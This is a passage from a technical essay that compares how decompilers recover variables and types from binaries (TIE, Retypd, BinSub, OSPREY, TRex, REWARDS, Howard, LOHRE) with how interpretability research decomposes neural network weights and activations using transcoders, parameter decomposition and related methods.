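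A routine that copies memory byte by byte touches every byte of a stack frame. If the layout reflected those accesses, the whole frame would become an array of single bytes, so Balakrishnan ignored any access that could touch more than 500 locations.

Even when an analysis identifies memory accesses accurately, it can recover a layout that a programmer would be unlikely to write. In Balakrishnan's main example, a loop fills an array of five points, and the function then returns the y field of the first point. Because one instruction accesses that field separately, the method reports the first point as two integers, followed by an array of four points, even though every byte boundary is correct.

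Balakrishnan compared the results with debug information on 16 C++ programs of 252 to 5,371 instructions. A variable counted as correct if its size and position matched. The combined method correctly recovered 88 per cent of local variables and 89 per cent of heap fields, while the offset heuristic recovered 83 and 0 per cent. The gain on local variables was small because few of the programs had local structs. The heuristic failed on heap fields because the code reaches heap data only through pointers.

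The analysis did worse on larger programs. On common Windows programs, it produced fully useful information for only about 6 per cent of the memory reads through computed addresses, compared with 46 per cent on the C++ programs. This was partly because widening often left an array index with no upper limit. The analysis was also slow, taking almost two and a half hours on one program of 55,586 instructions.

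### Giving up soundness for speed

*Scalable Variable and Data Type Detection in a Binary Rewriter* (ElWazeer, Anand and colleagues, 2013) made the analysis fast enough for large programs by not requiring it to find every possible address. In variable recovery, a missed address usually means one missed variable boundary, and no method finds every boundary anyway. A missed address could be dangerous in a tool that has to prove a program safe.

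Their tool limits how many addresses it records for each pointer and stops after a fixed number of rounds. It ignores the order in which instructions run and does not follow pointers through calls whose targets the program computes at run time. The limit on rounds affects longer chains of pointers most, but ElWazeer and colleagues expect few variables to have more than four levels of pointers.

The tool took an average of 1.7 seconds per 10,000 instructions, which they calculate is 352 times as fast as DIVINE. It analysed the compiler gcc, with 934,292 instructions, in about six minutes. On the C programs in a standard benchmark suite, 86 per cent of its variables matched the debug information. This is close to DIVINE's 88 per cent, but the two teams used different programs, so the figures don't measure how much the shortcuts reduce accuracy.

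ElWazeer and colleagues also added a rule for grouping. When a program adds a constant to a pointer, the tool treats the pointer as the start of a struct and the constant as the offset of a field. In Zheng and colleagues' function, the rule would put both fields of p into one struct because of the write 4 bytes past the address in pp, whereas Hex-Rays printed them as two unrelated variables. The function has no similar access linking the bytes at −0x30 and −0x28. The rule would join them if the function passed the address −0x30 to other code that read from 8 bytes past it.

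Analysts still use methods of this kind. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) classifies 277 of 394 primary studies as classical, meaning that their central mechanism is not a learned model.

### Weights as memory accesses

Suppose a layer of neurons computes ReLU(Wx + b) from an activation x. Neuron j depends on x only through the dot product wⱼ·x, where wⱼ is row j of W. The rows therefore determine what the layer reads from x, much as the addresses in a program's instructions determine which bytes it reads. A change to x that is perpendicular to every row has no effect on the layer, just as changing bytes that a program never reads has no effect on the program.

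However, most rows read almost the whole activation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) study a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, in which 3,072 neurons per layer read an activation of 768 numbers. A trained neuron generally puts some weight on all of those numbers, so its row resembles the copying routine that touches a whole stack frame. Balakrishnan could discard such accesses, but discarding such rows in a network would leave hardly any. Researchers instead look for a set of simpler reads that together do the same computation.

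### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide, sparse replacement for one layer of neurons, which in a transformer is usually called an MLP. Its formula resembles that of an SAE, but its target is the MLP's output instead of its own input:

```
z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
MLP(h) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec
```

Each latent reads one direction of the input h and writes one direction of the output. A cross-layer transcoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, lets a latent also write to the outputs of later MLPs (*CLT-Forge*, 2026), so one latent can represent something the network builds up over several layers.

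Transcoders use the network's weights only indirectly, by learning from recorded inputs and the outputs those weights produced, much as SAEs learn from recorded activations. Trained transcoders do have weights of their own, and the dot product of one latent's writing direction with a later latent's reading direction measures their direct connection on any input. But this connection is between transcoder latents, and it is informative about the network only if the transcoders compute their outputs in the same way the network does.

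A local replacement model, which researchers often use to study a prompt with transcoders, can't test this. It reuses the attention patterns from the original run (attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens) and adds a correction for each transcoder error. It matches the original model exactly on that prompt, but only because the corrections supply whatever the transcoders miss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that such a model can't explain why attention draws information from particular tokens, since its attention patterns are fixed.

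Without those aids the match is much worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a model running entirely on cross-layer transcoder outputs made the same top prediction as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for its smallest model, but on a few narrow tasks, with 50 prompts per stage. Errors also build up across layers. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image model stayed close to its original performance when transcoders replaced only the late MLPs, but got worse when they replaced all of them.

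*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests more directly how a layer reads its input. It compares Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. A transcoder could produce the right output on recorded inputs and still respond wrongly to small changes. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, six transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the MLP's own neurons on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Almost all of the transcoders' agreement came from latents that closely resembled single neurons, and the other latents contributed only about 0.1 in most layers. I think this is a serious problem for the idea that these transcoders found the directions the network really reads, because most of what they got right was already visible in the neurons.

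### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition avoids the replacement and divides the network's own matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues call their version adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each matrix as a sum of simple parts:

```
W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ
```

Part c maps an activation x to (v_c·x)u_c, so it reads from the direction v_c and writes to the direction u_c. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows superposition. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small.

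Many sets of parts add up to the same matrix, so VPD needs a further criterion. For each token, a separate network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1 for every part. VPD then multiplies each part by a number m between g and 1 and runs the model with the altered weights. A part with importance 1 stays unchanged, while a part with importance 0 may be removed, kept or kept in part. Training penalises any change in the model's output. It also penalises high importance, so that each token needs few parts. Some multipliers are random. In the adversarial step, an optimiser picks others to change the output as much as possible.

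Switching off all the unimportant parts at once would be easier, but two parts that cancel each other could then both pass as unimportant. The stricter test also discourages the splitting that Leask and colleagues found in SAEs. If VPD replaced one general part with many narrow copies and marked only one as important on each input, the random multipliers would partly switch the others back on and distort the output.

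When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. This is the best evidence so far that the weights can determine how finely to divide a network, which activations alone could not do in the example of coloured shapes. The evidence comes mainly from one language model with 67 million parameters, though the team saw the same pattern in toy models and a smaller language model.

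Transformers divide attention into heads that run in parallel, and researchers have often treated a head as the natural unit. Using VPD, which also handles attention, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of parts that makes the model attend to recent tokens. Each part spanned several heads, and removing the interaction between them destroyed this behaviour in every head that had it. Architectural boundaries, like fixed offsets in a program, may therefore be a poor guide to where a unit ends.

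The decomposition is far from exact. On average it marked 205 parts per token as important, about 2 per cent of those in use. With only those parts switched on, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The output held up reasonably well under 20 steps of adversarial optimisation but degraded badly under 160. VPD beat transcoders at every level of sparsity under their usual training objectives, but had no clear lead when the team matched the objectives.

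Weights do not remove all ambiguity either. In the earlier example with activations (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), one neuron read only the first coordinate and another computed ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Their weights form a matrix that splits in two ways:

```
[1 0]   [1 0]   [0 0]   [1 0]   [0 0]
[1 1] = [0 0] + [1 1] = [1 0] + [0 1]
```

The first split has one part per neuron, and the second has one part per coordinate. In both splits, (1,0) needs one part, (0,1) needs none because neither neuron fires, and (1,1) needs both. VPD's penalties are therefore the same for both splits. More data could make them differ. For example, an activation of (2,0) makes both neurons fire, which takes two parts in the first split but only one in the second. So even a method that works on the weights depends on which inputs the researcher supplies.

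### Structs and multi-dimensional features

Some features may take several numbers to represent. For example, a network could represent the day of the week as a position on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. That takes two coordinates, and neither means much alone. A decomposition into single directions would then resemble a decompiler that finds the fields of a struct but doesn't group them together.

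VPD has this problem because each of its parts reads a single direction. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a second stage, which keeps merging parts into groups as long as this shortens a description of which ones the network uses. Parts that are usually important on the same inputs tend to end up together. The team rarely used the groups, because most parts were understandable alone, and they did not tune the group-size setting very carefully. Earlier experiments on toy models are more encouraging, since parameter decomposition recovered multi-dimensional mechanisms that researchers had built in.

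ElWazeer and colleagues' rule for structs groups two fields if the program reaches both from the same starting address, regardless of when it uses them. This is stronger evidence than joint use, because a loop uses its counter and its array on every pass even though they are separate variables. A network has no addresses, but a researcher could check whether later weights read many different mixtures of two directions. If they do, the plane containing both directions is a better unit than either direction alone. If later weights read the two directions only separately, there is little reason to group them, however often they are active together.

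Even a correct group lacks the fixed boundaries that separate a struct's fields. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane describe the plane equally well, as the SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial test showed.

A more ambitious approach would divide the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces, as a stack frame is divided into variables. Each subspace could have as many dimensions as its feature needs, and a researcher could test the division by changing the activation in one subspace and checking that computations that use the others stay the same. However, a space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 384 perpendicular planes, while a VPD decomposition of a model that wide had about 10,000 parts in use. Those parts are spread across many matrices in four layers, so their number is not a count of features at one point. Still, if superposition is common, the subspaces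 will have to overlap or each hold several features that the network seldom uses together, much as a register holds different values in turn.

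## Inferring types from constraints

After a decompiler finds a variable, it still has to work out what type of data the variable holds. Type inference turns each use of the variable into a constraint on its type, then looks for types that satisfy all the constraints together.

### What instructions and library calls reveal

Lee and colleagues built a tool called TIE that works this way. TIE gives a register a new name each time the program writes to it, because compiled code reuses registers. Where two branches of the code meet, it adds a name for the value that could have come from either. Every name has its own unknown type, and the instructions then supply constraints:

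| What the code does with a value | What this implies |
|---|---|
| Loads or stores data at the address it gives | It is a pointer |
| Jumps to it | It is the address of code |
| Uses it in signed division | It is a signed integer |
| Adds it to another 32-bit value | Both are numbers, or one is a pointer and the other a number |
| Passes it to `strlen` | It is a pointer to characters |

Addition leaves several possibilities open. TIE tries each one, rejects those that contradict other constraints, and merges the rest into a more general answer.

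The call to `strlen` is the most informative line in `foo`. TIE has a list of the input and output types of standard library functions, in which `strlen` takes a pointer to characters and returns an unsigned integer. `foo` copies the four bytes at +8 to where `strlen` reads its input, so `buf` is a pointer to characters. It writes the return value to the address stored at +12, so `out` is a pointer to an unsigned integer. It then loads that integer, subtracts one and stores the result in `c`. This makes `c` a number, but doesn't show whether it is signed, because subtraction works the same way on signed and unsigned integers.

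TIE handles such partial knowledge with a lattice, an ordering of types from general to specific. For 32-bit values, the main part looks like this:

```
any type
  32-bit value
    number
      signed integer
      unsigned integer
    pointer
conflict (below everything: no type fits)
```

A type is a subtype of the more general types above it in the lattice, so its values can safely appear wherever the program expects one of those types. For each variable, TIE keeps an upper and a lower bound in the lattice and tightens them as constraints arrive. It passes bounds along chains of subtypes, so if x is a subtype of y and y is a subtype of z, a lower bound on x is also a lower bound on z. For the variable `c` in `foo`, TIE ends with "unsigned integer" as the lower bound and "32-bit value" as the upper bound. It prints the lower bound unless that bound is a conflict. This gives the right type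 for all three variables.

On 87 small Unix utilities, TIE's types were 28 per cent closer to the source than those of Hex-Rays when TIE analysed each function alone, and 38 per cent closer when it also passed types between functions. Some of its apparent errors came from the source code. For example, one utility stores the result of `strlen` in a signed variable, although the library declares it unsigned.

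### How equal types spread an error

Many tools, including TIE, force both variables in an assignment such as `a = b` to have the same type, which is called unification. *Polymorphic Type Inference for Machine Code* (Noonan, Loginov and Cok, 2016) collects cases from real programs where unification goes wrong.

Suppose a function takes an integer and a pointer, and a program passes zero for both. A compiler will often set `eax` to zero once and use it for both inputs. Unification then gives the integer the same type as `eax`, and `eax` the same type as the pointer, so the integer and the pointer end up with the same type. Any variable that another call passes to either input also gets that type.

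A small mistake in an earlier stage of the analysis can do even more damage. Compilers sometimes use `push ecx` only to reserve four bytes for a local variable. If the analysis mistakes `ecx` for an input to the function, every caller appears to pass whatever `ecx` held. Unification then gives these unrelated values, and every variable they came from, the same type. Noonan and colleagues began with a unification-based design and found that the special rules needed to contain such errors soon became a disproportionate part of the analysis.

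Subtyping avoids this because it has a direction. Write X ≤ Y for "X is a subtype of Y". The call with two zeros gives

```
zero ≤ integer input
zero ≤ pointer input
```

and nothing in these two lines relates the integer to the pointer. A false constraint can still send a wrong type downstream, but it doesn't automatically return upstream and enter other branches. Noonan and colleagues' own results show that downstream errors matter. Their tool, Retypd, also infers which pointers a function only reads from, and it found 98 per cent of those that programmers had marked. Most of the misses came from one or two common library functions that it had analysed poorly, and the errors then spread to their callers.

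### Retypd

Pointers make subtyping harder, because a program can write through one pointer and read through another:

```
p = q
*p = x
y = *q
```

Here p and q hold the same address, so the value of x ends up in y. The copy in the first line gives Q ≤ P, where Q and P are the types of q and p. If each pointer type had a single "contents" type, the constraint between the contents of Q and P would need a direction. One direction would miss the flow from x to y in this program, and the other would miss it in a program that writes through q and reads through p. Making the contents types equal would catch both flows, but it would bring back unification.

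Retypd instead gives each pointer two types, one for what a program may store through it and one for what it may load. The path from x to y is then a chain of subtypes:

```
X ≤ P.store ≤ Q.store ≤ Q.load ≤ Y
```

The first step comes from the write and the last from the read. The second holds because p is a copy of q, so anything written through p must also be allowed through q. The third holds because a program can later load whatever it stores at an address.

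Retypd also supports polymorphism, which lets one function work with many types. The library function `malloc` reserves a block of memory and returns its address, and different callers store different types of data in the block. If `malloc` had only one return type, every block in the program would seem to have the fields of every other block. Retypd therefore gives `malloc` the type "for any type τ, takes a size and returns a pointer to τ", and makes a fresh copy of τ for each call. It also infers such types for the program's own functions, because many programs wrap `malloc` in one of them.

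Bosamiya and colleagues left polymorphism out of TRex, arguing that it helps only in a few toy examples because compilers tend to produce separate, specialised code for each type. They could not obtain Retypd to test this, and a public reproduction of it failed on small examples. Polymorphism may still suit Retypd's design but be unnecessary in TRex, which works on one function at a time and so never has to reconcile different callers.

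Some of the hundreds of entries in Retypd's lattice describe what a value is used for. In one example, a function walks to the end of a linked list and passes a field of the last element to `close`, the library function that closes a file. Retypd infers that the field is an integer and that it identifies an open file. Knowledge of one library function thus reveals the purpose of a field in a struct that the programmer defined.

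On 160 programs, Retypd's types were on average 0.54 levels from the source types, on a scale based on TIE's lattice with a maximum of 4. In earlier tests, TIE scored 1.58 and ElWazeer and colleagues' unification-based tool scored 1.70. Those tests used different sets of programs, but Retypd also scored 0.51 on a newer version of the utilities used to test TIE. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from subtyping. TIE uses subtyping for operations such as addition but equality for assignments, and it scored only slightly better than ElWazeer and colleagues' tool.

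### BinSub's simpler solver

Retypd finds chains of constraints by building an abstract machine that follows loads, stores and fields. In the worst case this takes time proportional to the cube of the number of constraints. *BinSub* (Smith, 2024) showed that algebraic subtyping, a method from programming language research, can derive the same subtype relations more simply.

BinSub keeps two lists for each unknown type, one of lower bounds and one of upper bounds. Whenever it adds an upper bound, it requires every known lower bound to be a subtype of the new entry, which may add bounds to other variables. For example, suppose a program loads a number from a struct, adds one and stores it back. If t₂ is the type of the loaded value, t₃ the type of the sum, and `field` has separate store and load types as in Retypd, the constraints form a loop:

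```
int32 ≤ t₃ ≤ field.store ≤ field.load ≤ t₂ ≤ int32
```

BinSub passes `int32` from list to list until every variable in the chain has it as a lower bound. It then replaces each variable with a combination of its bounds and merges the redundant parts. C cannot express some of the results, such as a value that is both a pointer and a 16-bit integer, so a last step applies a fixed order of preference that puts pointers before numbers.

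Smith compared BinSub with an implementation of Retypd's algorithm in the analysis framework angr. On 1,568 functions, BinSub averaged 0.024 seconds per function, 63 times faster than the other solver's 1.51 seconds, and the types they inferred were almost equally close to those in the source (1.67 and 1.68 levels away). The comparison covers only functions that both solvers finished within a minute, and half of these had 18 constraints or fewer. Leaving out the timeouts probably understates BinSub's advantage, because BinSub timed out on 43 functions and the other solver on 161.

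### OSPREY's probabilities

All these solvers treat a constraint as either present or absent, although much of the evidence about types is only suggestive. *OSPREY*, by Zhang, Ye and colleagues, gives an example from the compression program gzip. A function copies a struct with two eight-byte fields from the stack to the heap, using one instruction to load all 16 bytes and another to store them. IDA, the package that includes Hex-Rays, treats this pair of instructions as evidence of a 128-bit floating-point value. Other instructions access the two halves separately, so IDA prints a union, a C type for memory that a program can interpret in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues conclude from TIE's published description that it would also print a union.

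There is plenty of evidence for the struct. The program copies the stack data to the heap block, the same pointer can point to either, and the same two instructions read the matching fields in both. OSPREY creates a variable with a probability for each possible conclusion, such as "these bytes are a field of that struct", and turns each hint into a rule that connects several of these variables. Hints for a conclusion usually have a strength of 0.8, and hints against it 0.2. The solver passes probabilities back and forth along the rules until they stop changing.

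A simplified calculation shows how this resolves a conflict. Suppose a struct is as likely as not, and three independent hints favour it while one opposes it. Each favourable hint multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the opposing one divides them by 4:

```
odds = 4 × 4 × 4 / 4 = 16
probability = 16/17 ≈ 0.94
```

OSPREY's rules overlap, so its real calculation is more complicated. It assigned a probability of 0.7 to the struct on the stack and 0.3 to the alternative of two separate integers.

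On 101 utilities, 90 per cent of the variables that OSPREY reported were correct, and it found 89 per cent of the variables in the source, compared with 70 and 77 per cent for Ghidra. Setting the strength of favourable hints anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9, and of opposing hints between 0.1 and 0.3, changed the combined score by less than two percentage points on a second set of programs. However, the accuracy figures are probably too high for all the tools. Bosamiya and colleagues examined some of OSPREY's output and inferred that its evaluation accepted any four-byte type as correct, whether the source had an integer or a floating-point number.

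### TRex's route from operations to C types

TRex first builds the structural type of each variable, starting from an empty list and adding operations as it goes through the code.

During this stage TRex merges the types of some variables, for example when the program copies one to another or compares them. Noonan and colleagues warn against treating types as equal in this way, but two features of TRex limit the harm. It doesn't pass types between functions, so a bad merge can't affect a function's callers. And merging two structural types just combines their lists of operations, so the merged type may include operations that don't apply to a variable, but TRex doesn't have to choose between an integer and a pointer.

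Colocation analysis then records which values the program accesses at an offset from the same address. A constant offset suggests a struct field, and a varying one suggests an array. The aggregate stage uses these records to decide which values to group. The grouping can be wrong because compilers sometimes read more bytes than a field contains or copy several fields at once, which makes fields of the wrong size appear. Eliminating this risk would mean reporting no structs, so TRex accepts some of it.

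The next stage, type rounding, looks for C types that support everything in the list. If the program multiplies a value, for example, TRex assumes that it could also divide it, since C has no basic type that allows one without the other. A value with mixed uses may need a union of several basic types, and TRex wants the smallest union that covers every observed operation:

```
minimise the number of ones in x
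subject to Ax ≥ b,   each xᵢ = 0 or 1
```

Here b has a one for each observed operation, each column of A shows which operations one basic type supports, and x selects the types.

Bosamiya and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard by a reduction from set cover, the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every element of a collection. They turn a set-cover problem into a rounding problem by treating each element as an operation and each set as a basic type that supports the operations in that set. The smallest union of types that supports all the operations then gives the smallest cover. A fast method for rounding would therefore also solve set cover quickly, and no fast method for set cover is known.

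TRex uses a greedy method instead. It starts with a union of all the basic types and repeatedly removes the one that supports the most operations, provided that the rest still cover the list. This doesn't always find the smallest union. If one type supports operations 1 to 4, another supports 1 and 2, and a third supports 3 and 4, TRex removes the first type and keeps the other two, even though the first alone would be enough. Bosamiya and colleagues find the results good enough for C.

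Finally, TRex names the structs and unions. A struct begins at the same address as its first field, so TRex keeps separate names for the two to avoid confusing them.

The linked-list function that defeated Hex-Rays, Ghidra and Binary Ninja shows how the stages work together. Each element has its integer at offset 0 and its pointer at offset 8, and the function follows the pointers to the end and returns the last integer. TRex produces two structural types, which in shortened form are:

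```
t31: eight bytes, points to t33
t33: four bytes, has t31 at offset 8
```

The recursion appears because the loop loads a pointer and then copies it into the variable the loop started from. TRex merges the types of the pointer and the variable, so t31 leads back to itself through t33. TRex therefore needs no separate search for recursive types. TIE rejects such loops as errors. TRex's final output is a struct with a four-byte integer and a pointer to the same struct. This matches the source except that the integer is unsigned, and nothing in the function shows whether it is signed. When Bosamiya and colleagues switched off the colocation and aggregate stages, TRex reported a pointer to a single integer, much as the three decompilers did. Ghidra's command for finding a struct on request found six fields but missed the recursion.

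TRex makes about 15 assumptions that the code does not strictly justify, and an analyst can switch off each one separately. One is that a function call leaves the stack pointer where the caller expects it. A memory error in the called function could break this, but without the assumption TRex could infer little about any code after a call. Bosamiya and colleagues want the rest of the analysis to be "conditionally conservative", meaning that its conclusions are true if the information it receives is true. If an assumption fails for a program, the analyst can disable it and keep the other inferences. Without separate switches, one wrong assumption would leave the analyst unsure which results to trust, and the same uncertainty would affect the results of other tools that use TRex's output.

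### Known meanings at a network's input and output

A language model has no library calls, but researchers know what its numbers mean at the input and output. Each input token has a fixed vector called an embedding. Each possible next token also has a fixed vector, whose dot product with the final activation gives the token's score, called a logit. These vectors could serve the same purpose as the signature of `strlen` in `foo`.

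Suppose a latent is active at strength z and adds to the activation along direction d, and let u be the output vector for some token. If we ignore later layers and the rescaling before the output, the latent changes that token's score by

```
z (u·d)
```

If a latent raises the scores of "Monday", "Tuesday" and the other days, we can infer something like a type for it without looking at the texts that activate it. The dot products of a latent's reading direction with the token embeddings also show which tokens would activate it directly.

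Transformers are well suited to this because each layer adds its output to the activation instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use an early layer's output. The 2020 post *interpreting GPT: the logit lens*, by nostalgebraist, applied the output vectors directly to activations from middle layers and often got sensible predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) found this method brittle and got more reliable predictions by training a separate translation for each layer. So, unlike a copied pointer in a program, the known meanings at the output don't carry over unchanged to earlier layers.

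Another problem is that a network's meanings are known only at its inputs and outputs, whereas a program can call a function with known types, such as `strlen`, anywhere. Smith notes that decompilers that rely on known function types do poorly on programs that use few familiar libraries. Latents in the middle layers, which are far from both inputs and outputs, may be similarly hard to interpret.

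Connections between latents are also much denser than data flow in a program. With 4,096 latents in each of two layers, there are almost 17 million dot products between writing and reading directions, and hardly any will be exactly zero. A unification-based method that treated every connection as a constraint would soon give all the latents one type. Equality would be the wrong rule even for the strong connections alone. If latents for Einstein and Marie Curie both activate a later latent for scientists, unification would give the Einstein and Curie latents the same type, while subtyping would make each a kind of scientist.

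Networks also have something like polymorphism. Some attention heads copy information about an earlier token, whatever that token is, much as `malloc` allocates memory for any type of data. A method that gave such a head a single output type would combine everything the head copies into that type.

OSPREY's probabilities look like a better fit for connections that vary in strength. But Zhang and colleagues explain that OSPREY's preset strengths work because many hints point to the one definite answer in the source. If a network has several equally good decompositions, a probability of 0.7 for one of them may have no clear meaning.

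### Describing latents by their operations

TRex's most useful lesson for interpretability may be to record operations first and choose a name later. Researchers often name a latent after the texts that activate it most strongly, which is like choosing a C type before looking at the instructions. A structural description would instead list how later weights use the latent: which tokens' scores it changes, which neurons it pushes past their thresholds, and whether attention copies it to other tokens or uses it to choose which token to read from. A latent used in that last way is the closest thing a network has to a pointer.

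This would be less informative than in a program. Processors have different instructions for integers, fractions and addresses, so a single instruction can rule out most types. Networks use the same few operations for everything, and only the weights differ. Such a description would still distinguish two latents that respond to the same texts but have different effects. Researchers could also copy TRex's switches and check whether a conclusion still holds when they change the cutoff for a strong connection or stop ignoring the rescaling before the output.

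### Matching units across layers

One way to spread a known meaning is to find the same unit in the next layer. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched SAE latents in different layers of Gemma 2 without activation data, by comparing the SAEs' weights after adjusting for differences in scale. It found that features persist over several layers.

A one-to-one match is an equality constraint, so an error in one layer affects every later link. If each match had an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, a chain of ten would be entirely right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). One-to-one matching also has no good way to represent a latent that splits in two or combines with another, whereas one-way constraints could handle both cases.

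### Integers and booleans in small networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) came closer to recovering types in the programmer's sense. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, they trained small recurrent networks, which read an input step by step and pass a vector called the hidden state from each step to the next. A network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit, for instance, has to remember whether to carry a one, which takes a single boolean (a true-or-false value).

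The MIPS method looks for hidden states that fall on a regular grid of points. If it finds a grid, it can relabel each point with integers or booleans and represent the network as a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. MIPS then searches for a short formula that reproduces the table and writes it out as a Python program. It produced working programs for 32 of 62 tasks.

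A short program that does the task is stronger evidence than a plausible label for a latent, because a wrong choice of integers would be unlikely to yield one. But MIPS depends on networks small enough for their hidden states to form a simple grid. In a large language model, one activation may contain many features at continuously varying strengths, and there may be no grid to find.

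## Inferring structure from recorded runs

Static analysis has to estimate which addresses a pointer might hold, and in Balakrishnan's tests those estimates got much worse on large programs. Dynamic analysis avoids the problem by running the program and recording the address and value of each access, but it provides no evidence about code that doesn't run.

### REWARDS: types from known calls

*Automatic Reverse Engineering of Data Structures from Binary Execution* (Lin, Zhang and Xu, 2010) presents REWARDS, a tool that infers types while a program runs. For each byte the program uses, REWARDS keeps a set of possible types, a list of other locations that must have the same type, and the time when the current variable was created. The time matters because stack memory that holds one function's variables may hold another function's a moment later.

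REWARDS gets types from "type sinks", the points in a run where a value's type is certain. These are system calls, calls to library functions such as `strlen`, and instructions that work on only one type of value. From each sink, REWARDS passes the type forward to wherever the program copies the value and back to wherever the value came from.

One example program has a global struct with two fields, a process ID (the number that identifies a running program) and an array of 16 characters. The program makes a system call to get its process ID, so REWARDS can type the return value in `eax`. When the program copies `eax` into the struct, the first field gets that type too. The program then copies the string "hello world" into the array with `strcpy`. Both inputs to `strcpy` must be pointers to characters, so REWARDS works backwards from them to type the local variable that held the string's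 address, the string itself and the array.

The array has 16 characters, but "Hello world" fills only 12 bytes of it, including the zero that marks the string's end. REWARDS therefore reports an array of 12 characters and four unused bytes. It would have found the full size only if the run had used a longer string.

Lin and colleagues tested REWARDS on ten Linux utilities, including `ls` and `ping`, and ran nearly all of them without options. Of the data used in these runs, REWARDS gave the right type on average to 97 per cent of the stack data, all of the heap data and over 85 per cent of the global data. Partly filled arrays counted as correct. Some errors occurred because the code accessed a struct's fields directly rather than through the struct's starting address, so REWARDS could not detect that the fields belonged together.

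REWARDS can also fail on data that a run does use. Lin and colleagues examined the memory of a small web server after a client connected to it. REWARDS labelled the client's address as an internet address because a library function returned it, but labelled the server's own address only as a string because the program never passed it to a function that would have identified it.

### Howard: structs and arrays from access patterns

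Slowinska, Stancescu and Bos (2011), in *Howard*, argue that REWARDS misses most of a program's internal data, since little of it reaches a known call. This somewhat overstates the problem, because ordinary instructions can also act as type sinks, though they usually reveal only basic types. Their tool, Howard, records how the program calculated each address, so it needs no known calls. If the program reached several locations from the same base address, Howard makes them fields of one struct.

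Suppose a function has a local struct with two integers, x and y. It first sets each one using an offset from the base of the stack frame, as if they were separate variables. It then changes y through a pointer to the struct, locating y by adding 4 to the struct's address. Howard infers from this access that y belongs to a larger object. Without it, Howard would report two variables.

Howard finds arrays by looking for loops that step through memory, either from one element to the next or at regular distances from a fixed base. It needs at least four accesses to recognise an array. Routines that copy or clear memory are a problem here too, because they make any struct look like an array of four-byte values. Balakrishnan ignored very wide accesses, whereas Howard compares the access patterns and uses the less generic one, so if one loop moves in steps of 4 bytes and another in steps of 12,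 it uses 12. It still mistakes some structs for arrays when all their fields are four bytes long.

To reach more code, Slowinska and colleagues used the programs' own test suites and KLEE, a tool that works out which inputs would make a program take each branch. Howard doesn't need every path through a function, and a single call is often enough. Even so, much of the code never ran:

| Program | Functions that ran | Variables in use |
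|---|---|---|
| wget | 298 of 576 (51%) | 1,620 of 2,905 (56%) |
| fortune | 20 of 28 (71%) | 87 of 113 (77%) |
| grep | 89 of 179 (50%) | 609 of 1,082 (56%) |
| gzip | 74 of 105 (70%) | 352 of 436 (81%) |
| lighttpd | 199 of 360 (55%) | 883 of 1,418 (62%) |

Slowinska and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, Howard correctly identified the memory that the programs used. But the runs used only about 60 per cent of the variables in the five programs, so even a perfect dynamic tool would have missed the rest. KLEE ran for a few hours at most, and longer runs might have reached more variables.

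### LOHRE: testing a guess by running it

A tool can also start a run at the function it wants to study, without first finding an input that makes the whole program call that function. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LOHRE*, combine this idea with static analysis and a language model. The language model reads the decompiled function, proposes a layout for each struct and gives every field a confidence score. LOHRE then picks the least certain field and builds two inputs that differ only in that field. An emulator, which imitates the processor in software, runs the function on both, and LOHRE compares how far each run got:

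```
depth = distinct blocks of code that ran + calls to external functions
```

A wrong layout often makes the function fail an early check or crash, so the layout that lets the function run further is usually the better guess. The language model also gets a short summary of what the function did with the field, and it can change the layout before the next test. Testing stops when every field has a confidence of at least 0.9, or after 20 rounds. LOHRE saves its conclusions so it can combine evidence from functions that use the same struct but never call each other.

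In one example, a function searches a hash table (a structure for looking up data quickly), and the language model can't determine whether an eight-byte field holds a pointer or a large integer. The function finds an entry and finishes normally if the field holds a pointer to a suitable object, but crashes as soon as it uses an integer as an address.

Jiang and colleagues tested LOHRE on RealType, a benchmark with known struct definitions, and on 4,280 functions from Windows 11. A struct counted as correct if its size and the positions and types of its fields all matched:

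| Version | RealType | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Full LOHRE | 57.9% | 35.6% |
| Without evidence from other functions | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| With full recordings in place of summaries | 30.3% | 14.3% |
| Without running anything | 19.3% | 9.2% |
| Best competing tool | 23.4% | 13.3% |

Without execution, LOHRE did worse than the best competitor on both datasets, so a better language model can't be the main reason for its lead. Access to an emulator isn't enough to explain the lead either, because a simpler agent with the same language model and tools scored 21.6 per cent on the most heavily optimised RealType programs, against 56.1 for LOHRE. LOHRE is slow, though, averaging 401 seconds per function, while its competitors took 2 to 14.

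Emulation failed in 16.2 per cent of RealType cases, mostly because of missing libraries and similar problems, which left LOHRE with only static evidence. The depth score can also mislead, because about 10 per cent of wrong guesses triggered long error-handling code and so got further than the correct layout. And if a function never accesses the last fields of a struct, LOHRE may find no sign of them, whatever input it builds.

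### How the dataset shapes an SAE

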